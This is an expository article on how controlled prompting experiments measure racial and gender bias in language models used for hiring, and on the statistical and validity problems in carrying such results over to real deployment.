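# From Controlled Prompting Experiments to Real-World Deployment in AI Fairness Research

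## What a controlled prompting study of fairness measures

Researchers in AI fairness study whether automated systems treat people differently because of race, sex, age or a similar characteristic, and whether these systems leave some groups worse off than others. Much of this research now concerns large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and write replies to instructions called prompts. Companies build these models into products that sort job applications, answer customers and give advice on health or money.

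Many researchers examine models with controlled prompting studies, which send prompts fixed in advance to an existing model and compare its answers across groups. Typically, the researcher changes only the name on a job application, such as from Greg to Jamal, and checks whether the model's verdict changes. Deployment is the use of a model by real people in a product or workflow, with consequences for someone. Whether a result carries over to deployment depends on its external validity, the extent to which it holds for people, inputs, systems and settings other than those tested.

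### Fictitious résumés and real employers

The design is older than language models. Economists turned to it because ordinary labour statistics could not settle whether employers discriminate. Employers see more than a survey records, so two workers who look alike in the survey may look different to an employer. Some early experimenters sent trained pairs of actors to job interviews instead. But no two actors match in everything an interviewer might notice, and the actors knew what the study was about, which could have affected their behaviour.

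Written applications avoid both problems. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés in 2001 and 2002. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to pick first names that were common in one racial group and rare in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not read as expected. They assigned the remaining names to résumés at random. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and those with African American-sounding names 6.45 percent, a difference of 3.20 percentage points. About 88 percent of employers treated the two groups alike, usually by calling nobody, while 8.4 percent favoured the White names and 3.5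 percent the African American ones.

Kline, Rose and Walters reported a far larger version in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, with up to four pairs per job, each pairing a distinctively Black name with a distinctively White one. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the White-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0 percent of the Black-named ones. The gap varied considerably between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

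The language-model version keeps the logic but replaces the employer with a model. It compares matched pairs of inputs that are identical except for an identity cue, which is a sign of group membership such as a name, a dialect, a past conversation or an explicit statement. These experiments can be stricter than the older ones. An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would become suspicious, so the field experimenters also varied schools, work histories and layouts, and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. A model that receives each request separately has no memory of the previous one, so the researcher can send it the same résumé word for word with only the name changed.

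Researchers have since used the method outside hiring. For instance, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) applies it to medical advice.

### A worked example with fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen models act as employers. They took about 6,000 real US entry-level job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 complete pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender. Only their first and last names differed, and these came from the lists used in the two field experiments.

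Gao and colleagues gave every model the same instruction: act as a human-resources manager screening an application, and reply with one word, "yes" to advance the candidate to a phone screen or "no". The prompt then gave the job posting, reduced to the firm, job title, location and date, followed by the candidate's profile as structured data. The posting left out duties and requirements, so the models had little information about the job beyond its title. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero, so that each model always picked its most likely word.

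The outcome is the callback gap: the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups are advanced. Gao and colleagues subtract the Black rate from the White rate, so a positive number favours White-coded names. With matched pairs the sum becomes very simple. Each pair falls into one of four boxes: both candidates get a yes, both get a no, only the White-coded one gets a yes, or only the Black-coded one does. Pairs in the first two boxes add equally to both rates and cancel out. What remains are the discordant pairs, in which the two candidates received different answers. If *b* is the number in which only the White-coded candidate advanced, *c* the number in which only the Black-coded one did, and *N* the number of all pairs, then

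callback gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *N*

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from May 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. The gap is therefore 100 × (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 points in favour of White-coded names. In the other 94 percent of pairs, the name made no difference to the answer.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, measures how likely a split as lopsided as 953 to 443 would be if each discordant pair had an even chance of falling either way. The statistic here is (510 − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5 percent level. Because the four pairs built on one posting are not independent, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings and obtained a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

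They add that this gap is larger than the human one, which they give as 1.6 points, citing Kline and colleagues. The headline figure in that experiment is 2.1 points, so it is safer to call the two gaps about equal. The overall rates were very different, though. GPT-3.5-turbo returned a yes for 91 percent of the profiles, so it screened out few candidates, whereas the employers contacted about 24 percent of applicants.

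The gap disappears or reverses in the thirteen models released from 2024 onward. Seven show a clear gap in favour of Black-coded names. Two more, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, also favour Black-coded names, but their gaps are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The remaining four show no significant gap. The results for gender are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender data favoured women. The table shows a selection of results from Gao and colleagues, where positive gaps favour White-coded or male names.

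| Model | Release | "Yes" rate, race test (%) | Only White-coded advanced | Only Black-coded advanced | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
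| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52 | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Discordant pairs, in which a model advances a profile under one name but not the other, show changes that the gap misses because changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5.4-mini has a race gap near zero but 1,775 discordant pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396. Its answer changed more often when the name changed, but about equally in both directions. GPT-oss-120b advanced so few candidates that somewhat under half of those it advanced were in discordant pairs. Some of these changes may reflect associations of particular names that have nothing to do with race, and some may be noise, since identical requests can return different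 answers even at temperature zero. A baseline in which the same profile is submitted twice would help separate the two, but Gao and colleagues report none. They also don't explain why GPT-oss-120b advanced 13 percent of profiles in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test under the same prompt. That difference is at least five times as large as any name effect in the study.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training of models to behave acceptably first pushed the gap past zero and then back toward it. That may be right, but they did not test it, and they have only one model from before the change. Release date does not fully explain the gap either, since two Llama models from the same company, released four months apart, differ by almost three points.

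A fairness result for one model version may not hold for another. Someone who read in 2023 that "language models prefer White applicants" and applied it to GPT-4o-mini a year later would have had the direction of the bias wrong. A fairness study should therefore name the exact version it tested, and a company that switches models needs a new test.

Even a fixed version of a model may favor men on one measure and women on another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o-mini, male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked for a salary estimate. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by about 1 to 3 percent. In the role of a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for the male versions, though in Gao and colleagues' test the same model had advanced women more often than men. The two studies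 are not strictly comparable, because Keita and colleagues' versions differed in more than the name. For example, they described men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When they gave both versions the same descriptive words in a smaller test, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the recruiter's estimate in three of four models. A model might well advance more women and still suggest paying them less, and a study that measured only callbacks would miss the pay gap.

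### Equal treatment and unequal outcomes

A matched pair detects disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of group membership. Disparate impact means unequal outcomes between groups in the real population, whatever their cause, and a tool can have disparate treatment without disparate impact or the reverse.

Suppose a model advances every applicant whose work history has no break longer than six months, and does not use names. A hundred people apply from group A and a hundred from group B. Sixty applicants from group A meet the rule, but only forty from group B do, perhaps because more people in group B have taken time off to care for relatives. If a researcher tests the model with matched pairs of applications that differ only in name, both applications in each pair get the same decision, so there are no discordant pairs and the callback gap is zero. The model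 still advances 60 percent of applicants from group A and 40 percent from group B.

A larger sample would not reveal this disparate impact. The researcher gives both groups the same qualifications to isolate the effect of the name, which removes the differences in work history that produce the unequal result. Finding disparate impact requires the applications that people in each group actually send, or records of what happened to them.

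The usual measure of disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the example it is 40 / 60, or 0.67. In US practice, values below 0.8 draw scrutiny, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. A low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, since the employer may show that the requirement is job-related.

Percentage points and ratios can give quite different impressions of the same data. The ratio of Black to White callback rates is 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study and 0.92 in Kline and colleagues'. The equivalent ratio of acceptance rates for GPT-3.5-turbo is about 0.98, although its gap in percentage points is practically the same as in Kline and colleagues' study. The model accepted so many candidates that a two-point gap barely lowers the ratio, yet it rejected Black-coded candidates roughly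 a quarter more often than White-coded ones. All these ratios come from invented applicants, whereas the four-fifths rule concerns real applicant pools, so a ratio of 0.98 in a prompting study does not show that a hiring tool would pass.

American law makes a similar distinction. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains that, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a disparate treatment claim requires proof of intentional discrimination, while disparate impact covers practices that are neutral on their face. Researchers use "disparate treatment" more loosely, because a matched pair shows that the identity cue changed the answer without establishing intent.

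The official status of the four-fifths rule is unsettled, though researchers can compute the ratio regardless. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which are applied by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which holds the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. The opinion binds federal agencies but not courts, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. The EEOC has since proposed withdrawing its decades-old hiring guidelines and sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to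 Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### From a prompt to a person's outcome

Several stages separate a model's answer from any effect on a person, and others come before the answer. The table shows these stages for a hiring tool alongside the test by Gao and colleagues.

| Stage | In a deployed hiring tool | In Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| User | A recruiter who decides when to use the tool and what to ask | Absent; one instruction, written by the researchers |
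| Input | Real applications of uneven length and quality, with a full job description | Generated profiles, with only firm, title, place and date of the job |
| Product | The vendor's software around the model, with its own instructions and filters | Absent; requests go straight to the model |
| Score | Often a rating or ranking of all applicants | One yes or no for each candidate, judged alone |
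| Cut-off | A limit on how many applicants go forward | None; the model may advance everyone |
| Human reviewer | Someone who follows, overrides or ignores the output | Absent |
| Consequence | An interview, a job, a wage or a rejection | None; the candidates do not exist |

A study with a fixed prompt therefore observes the model's score but only imitates the input. It leaves out the user, the product, the human reviewer and the consequence. It only partly captures the cut-off. A yes-or-no question makes the model apply its own threshold, which may differ from the employer's. If the study asks for a rating instead, there is no threshold until somebody chooses one. The answer format can also change the measured gap, which is another reason to treat the score in such a test as only a stand-in for the score in a product.

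A controlled prompting study borrows the design of the field experiments, but those experiments covered much more of this chain. Each application that Kline and colleagues submitted passed through the company's hiring website, any software and thresholds behind it, and the people who decided whom to call. The gap they measured reflected all of these stages together, and they could not see which stage produced it. Their measurement ended at the first contact, and they warn that such a study may miss bias that appears only later in hiring or among applicants with other qualifications. Bertrand and Mullainathan likewise could not translate their callbacks into job offers or earnings.

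The missing stages will matter more at some employers than at others. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies whose callbacks came from a few central phone numbers, and they suggest that human-resources practices may explain this. They found that the gaps varied little between the vendors whose software ran the companies' hiring websites. If that pattern also holds where language models read applications first, two employers could buy the same tool, with the same matched-pair test score, and still treat their applicants quite differently.

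## Stating the claim about deployment and choosing a design to test it

"Model M is biased" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify whom the model treats badly, compared with whom, or in which product. Two researchers could look at the same results and disagree about whether the claim is true. Published tests often have this problem. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 90 tests that use prompts to look for bias in language models. In 22 percent of them, it was unclear how a model should ideally behave, and in 11 percent it was unclear what bias the researchers were studying. One test had models fill the gap in "People who came from ... are pirates" and counted a preference for some countries over others as bias. But Austria has no coast, so an unbiased model might not rate it as likely an answer as Somalia.

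Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) offer a template for such claims in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*: measure the amount of some concept in a set of instances from a population. They stress that the population matters as much as the concept. A company that wants to know how often its search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use will probably overestimate the rate by a wide margin if it takes its sample from testers who try to provoke bad answers.

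A claim about deployment needs six elements. The table fills them in for an invented retail chain.

| Element | Question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whom does the claim concern? | People who apply online for entry-level jobs at the chain |
| Product | Which software, with which model version inside? | One vendor's screening tool, running model M as of 1 March |
| Task | What does the model do? | It rates each application from 1 to 10 against the job description |
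| Decision | What do people do with the answer? | Recruiters phone applicants rated 7 or higher |
| Harm | Who loses what, compared with whom, and how much counts? | Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer calls than they would with distinctively White names, by at least 1 percentage point |
| Period | When? | March to August |

The harm usually takes the most thought. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, divide it into the harm or benefit itself, the morally arbitrary factors that should make no difference to it, and the morally decisive factors that justify a difference. An outcome is fair, on their definition, if

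*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s*′, *d*)

for any two groups *s* and *s*′ and every level *d* of the decisive factors. In words, people who are alike in the decisive factors face the same distribution *F* of the benefit *b*, whatever their group. Take the earlier example of a tool that rejects everyone with a long break in employment and so advances 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. If the employer may legitimately count such breaks, the tool meets the definition. If breaks are morally arbitrary and the groups are otherwise equally qualified, the same tool with the same figures fails it. No experiment can settle which view is right, so the researcher has to state one.

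Truong and colleagues also ask for a threshold above which a difference matters, and they found none in the three widely used stereotyping measures they examined. A researcher who sets the threshold only after seeing the results can present a gap of 0.3 points as either bias or fairness.

### Four kinds of validity

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what the researcher measured. For example, a researcher who finds that Model M said yes to White-coded names 2 points more often on a set of postings needs more evidence to claim that the model discriminates in hiring. Four kinds of validity help to show where that broader claim might fail.

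Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A name that signals race may also suggest how competent or hardworking a person is, so a gap between two names may not be due to race alone. To reduce this problem, *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models allocate resources, uses 40 full names that human raters had judged about equally competent and hardworking. Average perceived competence ranged only from 3.20 to 3.33 across racial groups on a five-point scale. A name that signals race weakly can also make a gap look smaller than it is. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) cites a study in which people read certain Black first names as Black 75 percent of the time, and 82.5 percent of the time when a Black surname followed. If employers treated applicants with these full names as White the other 17.5 percent of the time, a true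 gap of 2 points would appear as 1.65.

The rating can also measure the wrong thing. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) distinguishes competence at a defined task from general suitability for a job, and warns that tests may measure familiarity instead. A tool described as rating suitability might partly reward familiarity with résumé conventions. Matched pairs would not reveal this, because both applications in a pair follow the same conventions.

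Fairness studies disagree most visibly on external validity. According to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), studies that show a model one application at a time have found favouritism toward women and minorities in some cases and penalties against minority applicants in others. Each study may be right about the models and prompts it used. The mix of inputs also matters. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that an audit can over- or underestimate a disparity if its queries do not represent the population the model serves.

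Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles real use. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) considers controlled tests useful but often unrealistic, for instance when models score biographies. A realistic test can still imitate a rare use. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) suggests that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. If so, a realistic screening test would reveal little about how a chatbot treats most job seekers.

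Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts the outcome it stands for. Suppose an employer tests five models with matched pairs and buys the one with the smallest gap. This makes sense only if smaller gaps in the test lead to smaller gaps in calls to applicants. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that 68 percent of the tests in their review examined only the underlying language model, and they knew of no study that clearly connected such results to the use of generated text. Researchers have since found cases where benchmark scores fail to predict bias in longer tasks. A lifelike test may not predict better than an artificial one, so a researcher has to check predictive validity against real outcomes.

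### Writing the assumptions down

Medical researchers face a similar problem, since models that do well in tests often do worse with patients. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, argue that this is mainly due to unstated assumptions about how people will use the model, rather than to poor benchmarks. Task assumptions concern whether the conversations in the test resemble those in deployment, which researchers can check with conversation data. Outcome assumptions concern what people do with the answers and how those people fare afterwards. To check these, researchers need a behavioural study, a trial or outcome records, however good the benchmark is.

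To show the difference, Raman and colleagues reanalysed a trial of medical chatbots with lay users, in which accuracy was 61 points lower than in the benchmark. They attributed 31 points to task assumptions and 30 to outcome assumptions. The 30 points are what was left after subtracting the 31, so they also include anything that the task comparison missed. They present the split as an illustration and do not expect the numbers to generalise.

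Their position is persuasive up to a point. Writing an assumption down lets others check it, but does not make it true, and the review by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues shows that many fairness tests are badly specified to begin with. Raman and colleagues propose a "BenchmarkCard", on which the designers of a test record facts such as who wrote the examples and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. Anyone planning a deployment then marks which of these facts hold in their own setting. Raman and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards improve decisions.

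The next table applies the idea to the retail chain, assuming the chain's only evidence is a yes-or-no test like the one by Gao and colleagues.

| Assumption behind the test | Type | Does it hold at the chain? | Can prompting test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applications resemble the generated profiles | Task | Unlikely | Yes, by swapping names in a sample of real applications |
| The model gets the same instruction and answer format | Task | No, the tool asks for a rating | Yes, once the vendor discloses its instructions |
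| Only the name signals group membership | Task | No, schools and addresses may do so too | Partly; real applications must show which cues occur |
| The vendor's software leaves the answer unchanged | Task | Unknown | Only if the prompts go through the product |
| Recruiters phone everyone the model approves | Outcome | No, they apply a cut-off of 7 | No, although a researcher can apply the cut-off to test ratings |
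| Recruiters follow the rating equally for all groups | Outcome | Unknown | No, this takes an experiment with recruiters |
| A call is worth the same to every group | Outcome | Unknown | No, this takes hiring records |

Raman and colleagues recommend testing the task assumptions first, then ranking the outcome assumptions and testing the most important. That order saves work, but it is worth checking early whether recruiters look at the rating at all, because if they ignore it, making the prompts more realistic is wasted effort. Raman and colleagues also say a few samples from deployment are enough to test task assumptions. This may be true in medicine, where accuracy can fall by tens of points, but a callback gap of 1 or 2 points takes thousands of pairs to detect.

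### From the tested gap to the deployed gap

Where the gap differs between contexts, such as types of job, the average depends on how often each context occurs. A researcher who knows the gap in each context can estimate the gap in deployment:

deployed gap = sum over contexts of (share of use × gap in that context)

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) weights language-model scores by deployment in the same way. In the invented example below, positive gaps favour group A and negative gaps favour group B.

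| Type of job (invented figures) | Gap in the test (points) | Share of applications (%) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Driver | +2 | 15 | +0.3 |
| Trainee manager | −6 | 5 | −0.3 |

The average gap is (0 + 2 − 6) / 3, or −1.33 points, if the contexts are weighted equally, which looks like a bias against group A, but it is zero if they are weighted by their actual shares. The gap for trainee-manager jobs is −6 points under either weighting, so for every 1,000 people from group A who apply for one, the tool advances 60 fewer than it would if they had group B names. A report should therefore give the gap for each context as well as the weighted average.

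The shares should describe the people the claim is about. If 20 percent of group A's applications are for trainee-manager jobs, 20 percent for driving jobs and the rest for shop work, the average effect on group A is 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 6, or −0.8 points. Using the overall shares would have hidden this effect.

Percentage points can be averaged in this way, but impact ratios cannot. Suppose half of all applications are for jobs where both groups advance at 80 percent, and half are for jobs where one group advances at 10 percent and the other at 5 percent. The two ratios, 1 and 0.5, average 0.75, but the overall rates are 45 and 42.5 percent, a ratio of 0.94. Statisticians discuss this as collapsibility, and *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) examines what it means for applying results from one population to another.

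The formula also depends on strong assumptions. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) sets out the general conditions for applying a study's result to another population. In the hiring example, the gap within each type of job must be the same in the test as in deployment, so the researcher must have measured every factor that alters the gap and differs between the two settings. The test must cover every type of job that the chain advertises. The model must receive the name in the same form in both settings, and "advance" must mean the same thing in both. Finally, one applicant's result must not depend on who else applies, which is false wherever applicants compete for a fixed number of calls.

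Degtiar and Rose point out that most methods of this kind correct only for differences between the people studied, and assume that the setting, the treatment and the measurement of outcomes stay the same. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, address differences in setting, using experiments on small loans in six countries to predict the loans' effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Six countries allow only five independent comparisons, but the model has nine terms for features of the setting, such as interest rates. Adding borrowers in the same six countries would make each country's result more precise but would not add a comparison.

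Boyarsky and colleagues give a small numerical example that also applies to hiring. Suppose a researcher tests a model first with a bare prompt and job titles only, then with the vendor's instructions and full job descriptions. The gap is 1.2 points larger in the second test. The chain uses the vendor's instructions with job titles only. The researcher cannot tell from these two tests how much of the 1.2 points came from the instructions, however many pairs each test included. Boyarsky and colleagues would report a range instead of a single number. If the two effects add up and neither can exceed 1 point, the instructions account for between 0.2 and 1 point.

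The researcher could run the missing combination of features in a prompting experiment, but this is much harder when the missing feature is the habits of a particular team of recruiters.

### The case for controlled prompting

Despite all these assumptions, prompting experiments are still worth running, because a matched pair isolates cause in a way that deployment records do not. If the name is the only difference between the prompts and the answers differ systematically, the name is responsible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends wording a causal claim so that it names what the researchers varied, the size of the effect and its uncertainty. One narrow but well-supported claim of this kind is that, in the test of GPT-3.5-turbo by Gao and colleagues, replacing a Black-coded name with a White-coded one raised the share of "yes" answers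 by 2.12 points, give or take 0.3.

Researchers can also run prompting experiments before anybody is harmed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* refers to a method that varies demographic details across 70 decision scenarios and can reveal discrimination before deployment. Invented profiles raise few privacy concerns. Prompting also costs little compared with a trial or a field experiment, although *Audit Me If You Can* warns that the fees for a comprehensive audit add up.

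Matched pairs are also statistically efficient. Suppose a researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 1 percentage point (a power of 80 percent) at the 5 percent significance level. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84. Each pair contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the gap, and for a small gap the variance of that contribution is roughly the share of discordant pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo this share was 5.8 percent, so

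pairs needed ≈ 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.01² ≈ 4,500

In unpaired data, such as records of real applicants, the researcher compares two separate groups of people. If about half of each group advances, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per group, and

people needed per group ≈ 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

That makes about 9,000 prompts, compared with 78,000 people, though the difference depends on the model. The 78,000 figure assumes a base rate of 50 percent, the worst case for unpaired data. At GPT-3.5-turbo's actual approval rate of 91 percent, about 12,800 people per group would be enough. With the discordant shares that Gao and colleagues report, the number of pairs needed ranges from about 1,800 for Gemma-4-31B to 11,900 for Llama-3.1-8B. Building several pairs on one posting could raise these numbers, but it made practically no difference to the width of the interval in the GPT-3.5-turbo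 data.

Reweighting also affects the calculation. If the researcher divides the pairs equally among the three types of job in the invented example, and the discordant share is the same in each, the weighted average needs about twice as many pairs, because four-fifths of the weight comes from one-third of the data. Dividing 4,500 pairs in proportion to use avoids this but leaves about 225 for trainee managers, just enough to detect a 6-point gap if 10 percent of those pairs are discordant.

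The two sample sizes answer different questions, however: the 4,500 pairs detect disparate treatment by the model, and the 78,000 records detect disparate impact.

### Comparing the designs

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) matches evaluation methods to the effects they can measure. Benchmarks measure a system's immediate output, but measuring longer-term effects on people and organisations requires studying the system in use. The table compares five designs for fairness research in a similar way.

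| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts: invented matched pairs sent to a model | Whether an identity cue changes the model's answer | Real inputs, users, decisions and consequences | The model |
| Log replay: stored real conversations rerun with one feature changed, such as the user's name | Whether the cue changes the answer in real conversations | How the user would have reacted, and any consequences | The model and stored conversations |
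| User study: recruited people work with the product under randomly assigned conditions | How people and product together change the result | Behaviour when jobs or health are really at stake | The product and participants |
| Field experiment: random assignment of a cue or tool in a live process | The effect on a real decision | Which stage caused it, and what happens later | A process open to outsiders, or the deployer's consent |
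| Outcome audit: comparison of recorded outcomes across groups | Disparate impact among real people | The cause | Decision records and data on group membership |

Log replay keeps much of the control of fixed prompts while using real inputs. The largest check of its predictions concerns misbehaviour rather than fairness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from ChatGPT, had a newer model write the next reply, and compared the rate of misbehaviour in those replies with the rate after the model's release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. For some of these types, all of them kinds of disallowed content, OpenAI also had sets of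 deliberately difficult prompts. On those types, replay predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts.

The rates themselves were less reliable. Williams and colleagues found that, averaged over all 20 types, replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming they would match the previous model's. It also underestimated the rate of one type 21-fold, mostly because it did not reproduce the live system faithfully. An error of that size would hide a callback gap of 1 or 2 points, though a fairness study that compares two names within the same replay might cancel part of the error.

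*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* points out that a researcher cannot replay a whole chat under another name, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else. Outsiders also rarely have access to a company's logs. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave weaker but still informative predictions.

For the retail chain, the claim is about whom recruiters call, so fixed prompts alone cannot confirm it. A field experiment measures those calls directly, but it may not be precise enough at a single employer. Kline and colleagues sent each company about 770 applications on average. If those applications were independent and a quarter of them led to a contact, the gap in contact rates at one company would have to be almost 9 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. An outsider is therefore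 unlikely to establish a 1-point gap at one chain. The chain itself could run several thousand matched pairs through its screening tool, then use its own records to see how often recruiters call applicants at each rating.

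## Checking how much the test itself produces the result

A test can show a gap between two groups even when the model treats them the same. An instrument effect is a change in the measured result caused by how the researcher built the test, such as the answer format or the order of a list. Suppose a model favours whoever comes first in a list, and the researcher always lists the White-coded name first. The results will show a preference for White-coded names even if names have no effect on the model's choices. Instrument effects can also hide a preference. A model given four identical résumés under four names may declare a tie, even if it would favour some names among real applicants whose résumés differ. A researcher needs to rule out both problems before asking whether a result carries over to deployment.

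### The same applications in three formats

FairFund-Bench found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote 12 invented profiles per domain and paired each with 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Some requests asked for a rating from 1 to 5, some for a yes-or-no decision, and some for a ranking of four applications, with ties allowed.

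For the rankings, the researchers built four kinds of bundle. They later showed the models the requests and asked what each one was for, either as an open question or as a multiple-choice question with "a test of fairness" among the options.

| Bundle | How the four candidates differ | Bundles tied (%) | Called a fairness test, multiple choice (%) | Called a fairness test, open question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
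| Transparent | Only in names that signal race | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Irrelevant detail | Only in a detail such as a hobby, with names from one group | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Disguised | In names that signal race and in quality | 0 | 70 | 2 |
| Placebo | In quality, with names from one group | 0 | 74 | 5 |

The models tied the candidates in every transparent bundle. They also did so in every bundle where the candidates differed only in something like a hobby, so the ties are not evidence about how they treat race. The evidence from rankings has to come from the disguised bundles. Across these, each racial group appears equally often at each quality level and in each list position, so the groups' average rankings are comparable even though the candidates in any single bundle differ in more than race.

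The placebo bundles have the same structure, except that all four names come from one group. The researcher divides these names into made-up groups and calculates the gap between them. Since the true gap is zero, the placebo shows how large a gap the design can produce by accident.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in each combination of three domains and three formats. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no format, the shortlisting rates of Black-named and White-named job applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points. Their main test, fixed in advance, was whether the Black–White difference in hiring changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

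Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average, equivalent to moving up one place in one of every nine rankings. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, but the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the study does not establish that order matters more than race. Rotating the order is still necessary, because if the White-named candidate had always come first, the order effect alone would have produced a false racial gap larger than the 0.067-position penalty for Asian names that FairFund-Bench reported.

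Rotating names across applications can also produce misleading results. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, one version seemed to lower the ratings of Black-named applicants by 0.32 points relative to White-named ones. Their schedule for assigning names had caused this by putting Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for the ones given White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

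### What the null result excludes

A study may find no significant gap because there is none or because the study is too small to detect it. One way to tell is to plant a disparity of known size and see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings. Planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 came out as 0.48 and 0.19. Those of 0.10 and 0.05 came out as 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero. The analysis could therefore reliably find large disparities, but not ones as small as those in dispute. Because the disparities were planted in the rankings, the check tests only the analysis, not whether the models associated the names with race, which the study did not measure.

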